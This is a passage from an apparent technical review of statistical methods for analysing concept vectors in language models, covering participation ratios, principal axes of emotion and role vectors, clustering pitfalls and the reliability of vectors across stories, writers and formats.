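The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For the four vectors, without centering, the nonzero eigenvalues are 20 and 10, so the ratio is 30² / (20² + 10²) = 1.8.

When the vectors have length 1 and the analysis is uncentered, this ratio depends only on the cosines. The λs add up to n, the number of vectors, because each vector has a squared length of 1. The squares of the λs add up to the sum of all n² squared cosines, counting each vector's cosine of 1 with itself, because both sums equal the trace of (VVᵀ)², and VVᵀ is the table of cosines. Therefore

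participation ratio = 1 / (mean squared cosine).

Scherbakov and colleagues scaled their 1,036 vectors from layer 25 of Qwen3-8B to length 1 and obtained a ratio of 10.3. The mean squared cosine is therefore 1/10.3, or 0.097, and a typical cosine has an absolute value of about 0.31. Leaving out the self-pairs hardly changes these values because the family is so large. For 1,036 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio would be about 830.

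Although the ratio is 10.3, it takes 46 axes to reach 90 percent of the total squared length in this family. Four axes contain 50 percent and six contain 64 percent. The ratio gives most weight to the largest axes because it squares the λs. If the first axis has a share f of the total, the ratio can't exceed 1/f². Here the first axis has 23.8 percent, so the limit is 17.7, however many small axes there are.

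### Emotions

Hollowell analyzed the 171 emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models, at about two-thirds of each model's depth. The table shows correlations between the positions of 45 emotions on the first two axes and the ratings of pleasantness (valence) and arousal that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977.

| Model | First axis | Second axis | First axis and rated valence | Second axis and rated arousal | Participation ratio |
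|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 12.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 12.7% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 7.3 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 13.6% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 8.4 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 12.9% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 8.3 |

In the 27B base model, the first axis runs from *terrified*, *hysterical* and *frightened* to *optimistic*, *kind* and *cheerful*. The second runs from *nostalgic*, *serene* and *depressed* to *playful*, *outraged* and *indignant*. Sofroniew and colleagues had found similar figures in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the two axes explained about 27 and 14 percent of the variance and had correlations of 0.81 and 0.66.

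The names of the axes describe them only partly. A correlation of 0.72 means that pleasantness ratings account for about half of the variance in the 45 emotions' positions on the first axis. That axis accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the vectors, so rated pleasantness does not explain most of the differences between emotions in this model.

Hollowell predicted that the first axis would account for a larger share of the variation in larger models, but its share fell by almost five percentage points from 2B to 27B. The correlation with valence hardly changed. Model size may not explain the drop, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch but trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one. Hollowell's participation ratios aren't directly comparable with Scherbakov and colleagues' 10.3 because Hollowell didn't scale the vectors to equal length, so long vectors,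 such as those for *playful* and *hysterical*, count for more than short ones, such as those for *troubled* and *upset*.

### Axes fitted to ratings

Principal-component analysis finds axes without using ratings, but axes can also be fitted to predict ratings. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried both. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labeled texts, with neutral texts as the contrast. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. They then used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to find the weighted sums of components that best matched the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. The fitted axes reached correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

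Fitting makes such correlations much easier to reach. After centering, 27 vectors span at most 26 axes, and some weighted sum of 26 axes can reproduce any 27 centered scores exactly, including random ones. Without the penalty, a fit that uses k axes explains k/26 of the variance in random scores on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.62 with ten axes and 0.88 with twenty. The penalty lowers these figures by an amount that depends on its strength. Picking the best single axis also raises the correlation. Random scores typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the best of 26 axes, which is not far below the 0.54 for arousal.

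A fitted axis therefore needs to be tested on data that weren't used to fit it. When Sun and colleagues applied their axes to 44,728 individual English words, the correlations with human ratings were at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal correlation to the lack of context, which is plausible because a single word is a very different input from a comment or a story. But this test still doesn't confirm the 0.87 on new emotions.

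Steering provides better evidence for the arousal axis. Adding it to the model's activations raised a separate classifier's arousal score for the resulting text by up to 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, with little change in valence. But other axes might have had the same effect. When Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to human ratings instead of the model's own, the cosine between the new and old valence axes was above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, the lowest cosine they reported was 0.65. Two arousal axes can fit the 27 emotions about equally well and point in noticeably different directions.

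### Roles

Lu and colleagues analyzed their centered role vectors in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, the first 4 to 19 principal components explain 70 percent of the variance.

Axes from models with different activation spaces can be compared through their loadings. A role's loading is the cosine between its vector and the axis, so each axis has one loading per role, and these can be correlated between models. For the first axis, which separates bards and ghosts from reviewers and consultants, the correlation is above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second axis in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* to individuals such as *teenager*, and the correlation between the two models is 0.89. Gemma's second axis runs from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the second axis of each of the other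 models is below 0.61. For the third axis, the correlation is only 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama.

The default Assistant was left out of the principal component analysis, but its position on the first axis supports calling that axis an Assistant axis. Lu and colleagues projected the Assistant's average activation onto the ten leading axes. With the two most extreme roles on each axis at 0 and 1, the Assistant is 0.03 from one end of the first axis and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the other nine. They also built an axis separately, from the average role to the default Assistant, and its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. They recommend using this separate axis in other models, because the first component is not guaranteed to separate the Assistant from other characters.

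A rerun with 240 traits instead of roles gave a similar first axis, with *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other.

These shares describe variation among the role vectors. In replies to real chat messages, the role components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the activation variance.

### Mixed concepts

The 1,036 pairs in Feature Stories include states, relations and dispositions, all built by the same method. Scherbakov and colleagues analyzed them without centering and could name six axes consistently. Each remaining axis has less than 2.5 percent of the total squared length, and neighboring ones are hard to tell apart. The figures here are for Llama-3.1-8B.

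| Axis | Share | Pairs that lie close to it, with their cosines |
|---|---|---|
| valence | 22.8% | collaboration against sabotage (+0.87); exploitation against mutual respect (−0.80) |
| order and boundaries | 12.6% | protocols against improvisation (+0.81); order against chaos (+0.76) |
| authenticity | 10.0% | authenticity against inauthenticity (+0.76) |
| self-expansion | 6.2% | seeking influence against avoiding it (+0.74) |
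| epistemic humility | 5.8% | noting uncertainty against claiming certainty (+0.70) |
| traditionalism | 3.7% | conformity against independence (+0.64) |

The first axis explains 23.8 percent of the variance in Qwen and 24.6 percent in Gemma. All six axes appear in the same order in the three models, and their loadings match at 0.93 to 0.99.

None of the six axes separates states from relations or dispositions. They describe what the stories are about, and the largest part of that is valence, the contrast between a good and a bad pole. Valence alone could account for a cosine of 0.6 between trust and honesty. If two vectors of length 1 have cosines x and y with an axis, that axis contributes xy to the cosine between them. The vector for earning trust has a cosine of 0.90 with the valence axis, so a vector for honesty would need a cosine of only 0.67 with that axis for it to contribute the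 full 0.6.

The average of the 1,036 vectors lies close to the first axis, which suggests that the good pole tends to come first in the list. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the average equals the average cosine, which is about 0.07 in random groups of these vectors. Centering would therefore remove roughly 7 percent of their total squared length, nearly all of it from the first axis, whose share in Qwen would fall from 23.8 to about 18 percent. If the order of the poles were random, centering would change almost nothing.

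The high correlations between the three models are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three were run on the same stories. A pattern introduced by the two language models that wrote the stories would appear in all three analyses. The same applies to the six Gemma models in Hollowell's study. Lu and colleagues' three models each generated their own replies, so their agreement on the first axis is more independent, although the roles, questions and judge were the same.

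### What moves the axes

The principal axes in Hollowell's models depend much more on which emotions are included than on which stories are sampled for each emotion. Resampling the stories moves the first axis's share of the variance by only about 0.09 percentage points. But when Hollowell refitted the axes in the 27B base model on random sets of 27 emotions, the number that Sun and colleagues used, arousal moved off the second axis in two-thirds of the sets. Its median correlation with that axis fell from 0.67 to 0.43. With only the 45 rated emotions, arousal was on the third axis in all six models.

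This happens because the second and third axes have nearly equal shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent in the 27B base model. If the shares were exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of those axes would serve equally well. Because they are nearly equal, a small change in the list can rotate the axes a long way within that plane. The plane is more stable. The best combination of the second and third axes has a correlation of 0.75 with arousal, and a fit that uses more axes reaches 0.89. The model's vectors contain arousal, but whether it has its own axis depends on the list.

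**Near-synonyms.** *Afraid* has a cosine of 0.987 with *scared* and 0.983 with *frightened*, so the list contains almost the same vector three times. Without centering, ten perpendicular concept vectors of length 1 each account for 10 percent of the total. If a researcher adds four exact synonyms for one of them, that direction accounts for 5 of 14 units, or 36 percent, and the participation ratio falls from 10 to 5.8, even though the model is the same. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their concepts for AI safety, so an axis for epistemic humility may rank where it does because many of the pairs are about admitting uncertainty.

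The principal components vary by layer. In the 27B base model, the first axis explains 43 percent of the variance at layer 10, about 27 percent from layer 27 to layer 34, and about 42 percent at the last layer. A larger share doesn't imply a stronger correlation with valence, which is only around 0.5 in the early layers but averages 0.74 from layer 27 to layer 34. The second axis is even less consistent across layers. With one sign convention throughout, its correlation with arousal is +0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and +0.67 at layer 31.

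Moving one layer can change the result. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. In the 2B base model, the correlation with arousal is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, so using layer 18 removes almost all of the apparent improvement from the 2B to the 27B base model.

Cleaning the vectors by projecting out the main axes of neutral dialogues has little effect at layer 31 of the 27B base model, where it raises the correlation with valence from 0.68 to 0.72 and with arousal from 0.62 to 0.67. The effect is much larger for vectors built from the token embeddings of the 2B and 9B models. Their first axis has almost no correlation with valence before cleaning (0.03 to 0.07) and a correlation of about 0.5 afterward, because the variation that cleaning removed had been large enough to determine the first axis.

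### Two recipes in one family

If a researcher pools vectors from two recipes, the difference between the recipes can become an axis of its own. Suppose a share p of the vectors comes from recipe A, with average m_A, and the remaining 1 − p from recipe B, with average m_B. Let D = m_A − m_B. The average of the whole family is

m = p m_A + (1 − p) m_B,

so A's average differs from it by (1 − p)D and B's by −pD. Variance here means the average squared distance from m. The distance between the two averages adds

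p(1 − p)²|D|² + (1 − p)p²|D|² = p(1 − p)|D|²

to the variance within the two families, and all of it lies along the single direction D.

With equal halves, |D| = 1 and a variance of 1 within each family, the difference between recipes adds 0.25 to the variance, bringing the total to 1.25. This 20 percent share requires no difference in meaning, and it is close to the 23 to 32 percent of variance that the first axes account for in the emotion and mixed families.

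Suppose both halves have the same internal axes as the emotion vectors, with valence explaining 27 percent of the variance and arousal 13 percent, and that D is perpendicular to those axes. In the pooled family, valence falls to 21.6 percent, the recipe axis comes second with 20 percent, and arousal drops to third with under 11 percent. If |D| is 1.1 instead of 1, the recipe axis comes first.

Offsets of this size are realistic. For the mathematical concepts, the offset from an outside baseline was about 1.5 times as long as the part specific to a typical concept. If half of a family used such a baseline and the other half used the grand mean, the recipe axis would account for 0.5625 / 1.5625, or 36 percent, of the total variance.

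If the vectors for fear and shame came from stories and those for honesty and generosity came from a model's replies, the first principal component might separate the two pairs. A reader could easily conclude that the model represents passing states differently from lasting dispositions, when the component might only reflect the difference between stories and replies.

A milder form of this problem may affect the role vectors. Lu and colleagues analyzed vectors from full and partial role-play together. They had 377 to 463 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 102 to 188 are second vectors for a role already in the family. In partial role-play the model still identifies as an AI, so the offset between the two groups probably points toward the Assistant. Combining the groups may therefore have enlarged the first axis. Repeating the analysis with only the full role-play vectors would show by how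 much.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest check is to compare the average position of each recipe's vectors on every leading axis. If vectors from different recipes lie at opposite ends of an axis, D is a likely source.

Subtracting each recipe's own average from its vectors removes D completely. It also removes any real average difference between the two sets of concepts, so if all the states come from one recipe and all the dispositions from the other, whatever distinguishes states from dispositions in general disappears. When the vectors come from named opposites, the average depends on which pole of each pair the researcher listed first. Centering does not change differences in spread. If one recipe's vectors are twice as long, they contribute four times as much variance per vector. Scaling every vector to length 1 corrects this, but it gives weak, noisy vectors the same influence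 as strong ones.

Building a vector for every concept with both recipes helps, because the two families then contain the same concepts, D reflects only the recipes, and centering within each recipe removes no differences in meaning. However, this doubles the work, and concepts without an obvious opposite suit only one kind of recipe. Using equal numbers of vectors from each recipe does not help, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Balancing the concepts themselves, for example by using one word per group of synonyms and as many pleasant concepts as unpleasant ones, requires the researcher to decide in advance which concepts are alike, which is partly what the analysis is meant to find out.

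Refitting the principal components with each class of concepts left out in turn shows whether an axis depends on any single class. This would be easy with Scherbakov and colleagues' 148 classes, but related concepts are often in different classes, so an axis can remain when any one class is left out and still reflect an overrepresented theme. A component that the recipe for constructing the vectors adds to every class will also remain, whichever class is left out.

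The meaning of a test against shuffled data depends on what the researcher shuffles. Hollowell shuffled the human ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched the observed correlation for either axis. This supports the names of the axes but doesn't test where the axes come from. Parallel analysis instead shuffles the entries in each column of the matrix separately and tests whether the first axis explains a larger share of the variance in the real data than in the shuffled data. Almost any family of concept vectors would pass, because activations vary mostly along a few directions. An axis produced by pooling vectors from different recipes would also pass.

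A more useful test for a pooled family is to shuffle the concept labels among the texts within each recipe and rebuild all the vectors. The differences between concepts average out, but the offset between recipes remains, so an axis that keeps most of its variance comes from the recipes. The comparison should use each axis's variance rather than its share of the total, because the total shrinks. The test requires activations for individual texts, not just the finished vectors, and it can't detect differences in style that go with a concept.

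## Clusters of concept vectors

Researchers often cluster a family of concept vectors and give the groups names such as "fear and overwhelm" or "cooperation and compromise". The usual clustering procedures return groups even when the vectors form one continuous cloud, so sensible-looking groups are weak evidence that a model has such categories.

### k-means

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The procedure picks k starting centers at random, then assigns every vector to its nearest center and moves each center to the average of the vectors assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until no vector changes groups. The final groups can depend on the starting centers, so researchers often try several starts and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance between vectors and their centers. Hollowell used ten starts for each run.

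The researcher also has to choose a distance measure. With Euclidean distance, long vectors influence the cluster centers more than short ones. Spherical k-means, which *FlashHead* (2026) applies to a model's token embeddings, compares only directions. The researcher must then decide whether to remove any component the vectors share before clustering them. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters token sequences rather than concepts, removes the variation common to all of them because it would otherwise dominate the distances.

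### Communities in a neighbor graph

Community detection works on a network in which each vector is a node linked to its nearest neighbors. A mutual 15-nearest-neighbor graph links two vectors only if each is among the other's 15 nearest, while a symmetric graph links them if at least one is. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, found that the choice between mutual and symmetric graphs matters most when the aim is to detect only the most significant cluster.

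An algorithm then looks for a division of the network with high modularity, which compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − γ(D/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number inside the group, and D is the number of link ends at the group's nodes. The resolution γ is often 1, and raising it produces more groups. For two triangles joined by a single link, m is 7, and each triangle has L = 3 and D = 7. Treating the triangles as two groups gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36, while treating the whole network as one group gives Q = 0. *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) introduced the Leiden algorithm for this search. The algorithm guarantees that every node in a group can be reached from every other node in it through links inside the group.

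In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), maximizing modularity gave at least two communities in every network of ten or more nodes, and in randomized versions of those networks. Finding communities this way is therefore not evidence that they exist.

### Why a t-SNE picture is not evidence

Papers often show clusters in a t-SNE plot, which places the vectors on a flat page so near neighbors stay near each other. Such a plot can show wide gaps between groups that barely differ. Adding the same amount to every squared distance between the original vectors, or multiplying them all by the same factor, doesn't affect the method. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so dividing every cosine by eight has the same effect as adding 14 to every squared distance and then dividing by eight. A set of vectors with cosines of 0.8 within groups and 0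 between them can therefore produce exactly the same plot as a set with cosines of 0.1 within groups and 0 between them.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this in general in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, using the silhouette score. This score compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is near 0 when groups barely separate and 1 when they separate perfectly. They showed that a plot with a score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as one likes. They also made two clear clusters disappear from a plot by adding one point at the center of the data.

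Scherbakov and colleagues color their t-SNE plot by Leiden community. If the colors largely matched the islands in such a plot, that would not independently confirm the communities, because the layout and the neighbor graph both depend mainly on which vectors are close together. Hollowell includes a similar plot of the emotion vectors, made with a related method, UMAP, and describes it as illustrative only.

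### Ten emotion families

Following the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hollowell used k-means to sort the 171 emotion vectors in each of six Gemma 2 models into ten families. In the 27B base model, the families range in size from four emotions (Weary Lethargy) to 32 (Low Mood and Depletion). On average, 71 to 76 percent of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors are in its own family, depending on the model. Random groups of the same sizes as the 27B base model's families would give about 12 percent. But k-means groups nearby vectors by design, so its families would have a higher percentage than random groups even if the vectors formed no distinct clusters.

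The measure is also biased against small families. Weary Lethargy has the lowest score, 0.28, but it has only four members, so at most three of each emotion's ten neighbors can be in the family, and the highest possible score is 0.30. Stunned Astonishment scores 0.45 but is a much looser family, because with twelve members it could score up to 1.0.

Hollowell then repeated the clustering with different random seeds and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index. For every pair of emotions, this index checks whether two partitions treat the pair alike, by putting the two emotions together in both or apart in both. It then corrects for chance. If N is the number of pairs, A and B are the numbers that each partition puts together, and T is the number that both put together, then

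adjusted Rand index = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one run sorts six emotions into two groups of three, and another moves one emotion across, making groups of two and four. Of the 15 pairs of emotions, 6 share a group in the first run, 7 in the second, and 4 in both. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, counting those separated in both, but the index is only (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Here 2.8 is the number of pairs expected to share a group in both runs by chance (6 × 7 / 15), and 6.5 is the mean of 6 and 7.

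In the six Gemma models, the average index between seeds is 0.66 to 0.72. With ten families of the sizes found in the 27B base model, an index of 0.69 means that about 73 percent of the pairs of emotions that share a family in one run also share one in another. The runs disagree because many emotions lie between families, not because of sampling noise, since the vectors are the same in every run. *Infatuated*, for example, has a cosine of 0.55 with *aroused* and at most 0.28 with any other emotion, and the emotions with these weaker similarities are spread across several families.

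The same instability affects comparisons between models. In each of Hollowell's nine comparisons, the two models' tables of cosines had a similarity above 0.99, but the index comparing their families ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. So two models can have almost the same geometry and still appear to have different emotion families. The families for joy, anger and fear are more stable, and they also best match the families of the same names in Claude.

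The choice of ten clusters was carried over from the earlier study, and the data don't favor it over other numbers. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) clustered seven models' activations for 36,308 individual Reddit comments, rather than concept vectors, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 35. In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters, which roughly separated positive from negative comments. Linear classifiers could still recover much finer emotion labels from the same activations, so the two clusters missed much of what the models represented.

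### Communities that mix kinds of concept

Scherbakov and colleagues clustered the vectors for their 1,036 concept–antagonist pairs together with the reversed vectors, for a total of 2,072 points. They report 30 communities with a mutual 30-nearest-neighbor graph and 25 with a mutual 15-nearest-neighbor graph. Using fewer neighbors usually produces more communities, so another setting may also have differed.

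Including the reversed vectors makes the graph symmetric, because any two vectors are as close to each other as their reversed versions are. Every community should therefore have a mirror image made of the opposite poles. With an odd number of communities, such as 25, at least one must either be its own mirror image, containing both poles of the same pairs, or have different boundaries from its counterpart.

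The cosines around individual concepts don't suggest sharp boundaries either. After empathy, the neighbors of warmth include emotional availability at 0.89 and care at 0.85, and the values keep falling gradually, with no gap where a cluster could end. Noise doesn't explain this gradual decline, since for all 1,036 pairs the distance to the nearest other concept is more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the vector's own direction.

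The "cooperation and compromise" community has 29 members. The table gives the average cosine between some of them and the rest of the community in Qwen3-8B.

| Member | Kind of concept | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| agreeableness | disposition | 0.83 |
| mutual respect | relation | 0.81 |
| bargaining | activity | 0.80 |
| de-escalation | activity | 0.76 |

A community called "getting it right" is even more varied. It includes conscientiousness, a trait of a person, and correct code, a property of a program, both at 0.76. All these vectors come from stories, and a story about correct code may well be about a conscientious programmer, so their grouping doesn't mean that the model confuses them.

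The average cosine between members is 0.76 in the cooperation cluster and 0.67 in the "getting it right" cluster, compared with about 0.07 in random sets of the same size. This comparison is circular because the algorithm chose members that were close together. The high cosines between the same members in the other two models (0.71 and 0.74 for cooperation) are more informative, although all three models were given the same stories.

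### Theme, evaluation or vocabulary

At least three things could explain the cooperation community. Its stories may have a common theme, such as people settling their differences. Its members may share an evaluation, since each vector runs from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Or the stories may share vocabulary, with words such as "together" and "listen" on one side and "refuse" on the other.

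Evaluation could account for much of the similarity within the community. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for mutual respect as opposed to exploitation has a cosine of 0.80 with the valence axis. If two members of the community both have that cosine, the axis contributes 0.80² = 0.64 to the cosine between them. The average cosine between members in this model is 0.71, so removing the axis from such a pair with an average cosine would leave (0.71 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.19. But evaluation can't explain why agreeableness and conscientiousness are in different communities, since both are desirable traits.

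Shared spellings are unlikely to be the main cause, because the stories are in five languages. A vector from one language typically has a cosine of about 0.95 with the vector for the same pair from the other four. If agreeableness and bargaining have a cosine of 0.8 in those four languages, agreeableness from Mandarin stories must have a cosine of at least 0.57 with bargaining from the others. Vocabulary could still be the cause in a broader sense, because a model may represent a word and its translation similarly.

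A researcher could separate the three explanations by writing stories for which the explanations predict different results. For example, two officials could bargain over how to divide a bribe, and in a contrast story one of them could refuse to bargain. The vector would still point from refusing to bargain toward bargaining, but that would now be a direction from good to bad.

| Comparison with agreeableness | If theme matters | If evaluation matters | If vocabulary matters |
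|---|---|---|---|
| bargaining over a bribe, in the usual words | stays high | turns negative | stays high |
| punctuality, a good trait with another theme and other words | low | high | low |
| ordinary bargaining, without the words typical of agreeableness stories | stays high | stays high | falls |

The explanations can also be true together. If they are, the sizes of the changes would show how much each contributes. The second row needs no new stories if the collection already has a suitable pair.

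### Checks on a clustering

A single partition doesn't show how much the groups depend on chance, so it is better to run the clustering many times, varying the random seed, the stories and the list of concepts, and report how often each pair of concepts ends up together. For the emotion vectors, the choice of stories matters little, as with the principal axes. When Hollowell resampled the stories, the tables of cosines almost always agreed at 0.9976 or higher. Leaving out random concepts is a harder test, because it changes which vectors lie between two groups and can connect or separate them.

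The next check is whether the groups are tighter than those in unclustered data with the same overall shape, because cutting any long cloud across the middle makes two fairly compact halves. If a family follows a single bell-shaped distribution and its main axis has 27 percent of the variance, as in the 27B base model, such a cut removes about 17 percent of the total variance even though there are no clusters. The two groups of comments that Iyer and colleagues found could be the halves of such a cloud.

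*Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes SigClust, a procedure that makes this comparison. SigClust fits one multivariate bell curve to the data, draws artificial datasets from it, and clusters each one the same way as the real data. It then compares the real and artificial data on the spread within groups as a share of the total spread. If the real groups are clearly tighter, the data don't come from a single bell curve, though they may still form a continuous cloud of another shape.

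Estimating that bell curve is difficult with 171 vectors in 4,608 dimensions. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) explains that the task reduces to estimating the variances along the principal axes, but this still requires an assumption about the many small variances. To test for communities, the researcher can build neighbor graphs from the artificial vectors and compare their modularity with that of the real graph. Comparing the real graph with randomly rewired versions of itself is too weak a test, because even a smooth cloud of vectors gives a graph in which neighbors tend to share neighbors.

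Clusters that match the recipes used to build the vectors are a warning sign. A researcher can check for this by computing the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and labels for the recipe, the story-writing model or the language. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, a classifier can usually distinguish Mandarin from the other languages using the activation difference for a single pair of stories. This does little harm to their vectors, because they all average over the same five languages, but vectors built from different languages could cluster by language.

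Vectors can all share an effect even when the index is low. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B on different traits and took the resulting change in activations as each trait's direction. All 276 cosines between these directions were positive, and about half of each direction's length lay along an axis common to all the training runs. The directions formed five clusters, which only partly matched how the traits grouped in the models' behavior.

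The last check is to vary the number of groups and the clustering method. Iyer and colleagues found that comments whose emotion labels differed but belonged to the same broad family were 1.7 to 2.2 times as likely to share a cluster as comments from different families. This result held for nearby layers, other cluster counts and other random starts. It was weaker and less consistent when they used a method that repeatedly merges the closest groups. They also measured distance differently for that method, so either the method or the distance measure could be responsible.

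A researcher can test whether states, relations and dispositions form separate groups without clustering the vectors. The test subtracts the average cosine similarity between vectors of different kinds from the average between vectors of the same kind, then checks how often shuffled labels give a difference at least as large. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses this test on directions for six moral foundations in two groups of three. There are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. With hundreds of vectors, the p-value can be much lower. But if most of the relations are about cooperation and most of the states are emotions, the test would detect the difference in theme. Shuffling labels only among concepts with the same theme avoids this, provided that each theme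 includes more than one kind of concept.

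## Whether a concept extracted in two ways agrees with itself

Researchers use cosines, principal components and clusters to compare vectors for different concepts. These comparisons mean little if two vectors for the *same* concept point in different directions, because the similarity between trust and honesty, for example, then depends on which honesty vector the researcher built.

A researcher can check a concept vector by extracting the concept again, either with the same recipe and new texts or with a different recipe. Psychologists call agreement in the first case reliability and agreement in the second convergent validity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, and only comparison with a second scale reveals the error. What counts as a different recipe is partly a matter of choice. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large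 language model research in psychology*, counts stability across equivalent prompts as reliability, but researchers need evidence that two prompts are equivalent.

### New stories, same recipe

Scherbakov and colleagues measured in three models how many stories a vector needs. They also measured how well a vector classifies new stories, as the chance that its reading is higher on a story for the concept than on one for its antagonist.

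| Stories per pole | Classification | Cosine between two separately built vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector built from 8 stories already classifies well, but a second such vector for the same concept points in a rather different direction. The errors in each vector are spread over thousands of dimensions and mostly cancel when it is used to classify a new story, but they still lower its cosine similarity with every other vector. Good classification therefore does not show that a vector is precise enough for comparing concepts.

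The disagreement behaves like ordinary sampling error. The formula for doubling a sample, 2r / (1 + r), extends to a sample k times as large:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Going from 8 stories to 128 makes k = 16, and the formula then predicts a rise from 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93, exactly as measured. It also predicts the step from 250 to 500. Between 128 and 250, however, it predicts a rise to only about 0.96, while the measured value is 0.99. This is probably because Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two poles independently in the smaller samples but kept each story with its partner from the same setup in the larger ones. The effect of a setup cancels only if both of its stories are in the sample. If this explanation is right, matching cuts the sampling error to about a quarter.

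In all three models, the pairs for truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and egoism against altruism are among the 5 percent that need the most stories. This hardly matters with a thousand stories, but a study that compares trust and honesty with a hundred short stories for each relies on some of the noisiest vectors.

Reliability figures can also be too high when the samples being compared overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that a vector from 150 pairs of texts usually has a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs, and concludes that about 150 are enough for most behaviors. But the 150 pairs are among the 500, which raises the cosine. If that cosine is 0.95, two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86.

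### Other languages, genres and writers

Scherbakov and colleagues also left out one group of stories at a time and compared the vector from that group with the vector from all the others. The median cosine was about 0.95 when the group was a language, 0.92 when it was a genre and 0.87 when it was the stories written by one model (Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Each model wrote 500 stories per pole, so sampling error alone would leave a cosine of about 0.99 and explains little of the drop to 0.87. The difference between the models' vectors again barely shows in classification, where the vector from one model's stories ranked the other model's stories with a median accuracy of at least 0.993.

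The writer seems to matter more than the genre in these figures because the comparisons are uneven. One writer is compared with one other, but one genre is compared with the average of nine, in which the peculiarities of single genres partly cancel. If the genre-specific parts of the vectors are equally large and unrelated to each other, a cosine of 0.92 with the average of nine corresponds to about 0.86 between two single genres. The same calculation gives 0.92 for two languages. By this estimate, changing the writer rotates a vector about as much as changing the genre, and more than changing the language, even though a new language replaces nearly every word.

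The released vectors average over both writers, so they depend less on either one. If two new writers differed from these two as much as these two differ from each other, the averaged vectors from the two pairs would have a cosine of about 2 × 0.87 / 1.87 = 0.93. For new stories from the same writers, the corresponding cosine is 0.997.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, crossed writers with readers. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and each model then read both collections. In all four combinations, the first principal component of the emotion vectors reached a correlation between 0.72 and 0.83 with human ratings of pleasantness. For arousal and the second component, the highest correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's. Since both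 readers show the gap, it comes from the stories. It does not follow that Apertus's stories lack arousal, because arousal can easily move to a lower axis, and nine stories per emotion leave a lot of noise. Splitting each collection in half would show how much the axes move without any change of writer.

### The same story in another format

The format used to present a story to the model can change the vector too. Scherbakov and colleagues tried five formats, including bare text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. Averaged over all concepts, the cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98.

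The concepts whose vectors rotate most between formats are about how someone produces and presents an answer. They include verbosity, reasoning procedures (such as working backward from the goal), and self-reference (such as mentioning one's training). Emotional and moral concepts, such as comforting against tormenting or violence against safety, barely rotate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agreement between formats is 0.89 for working backward and 0.97 for comforting. The ranking of concepts is similar in all three models.

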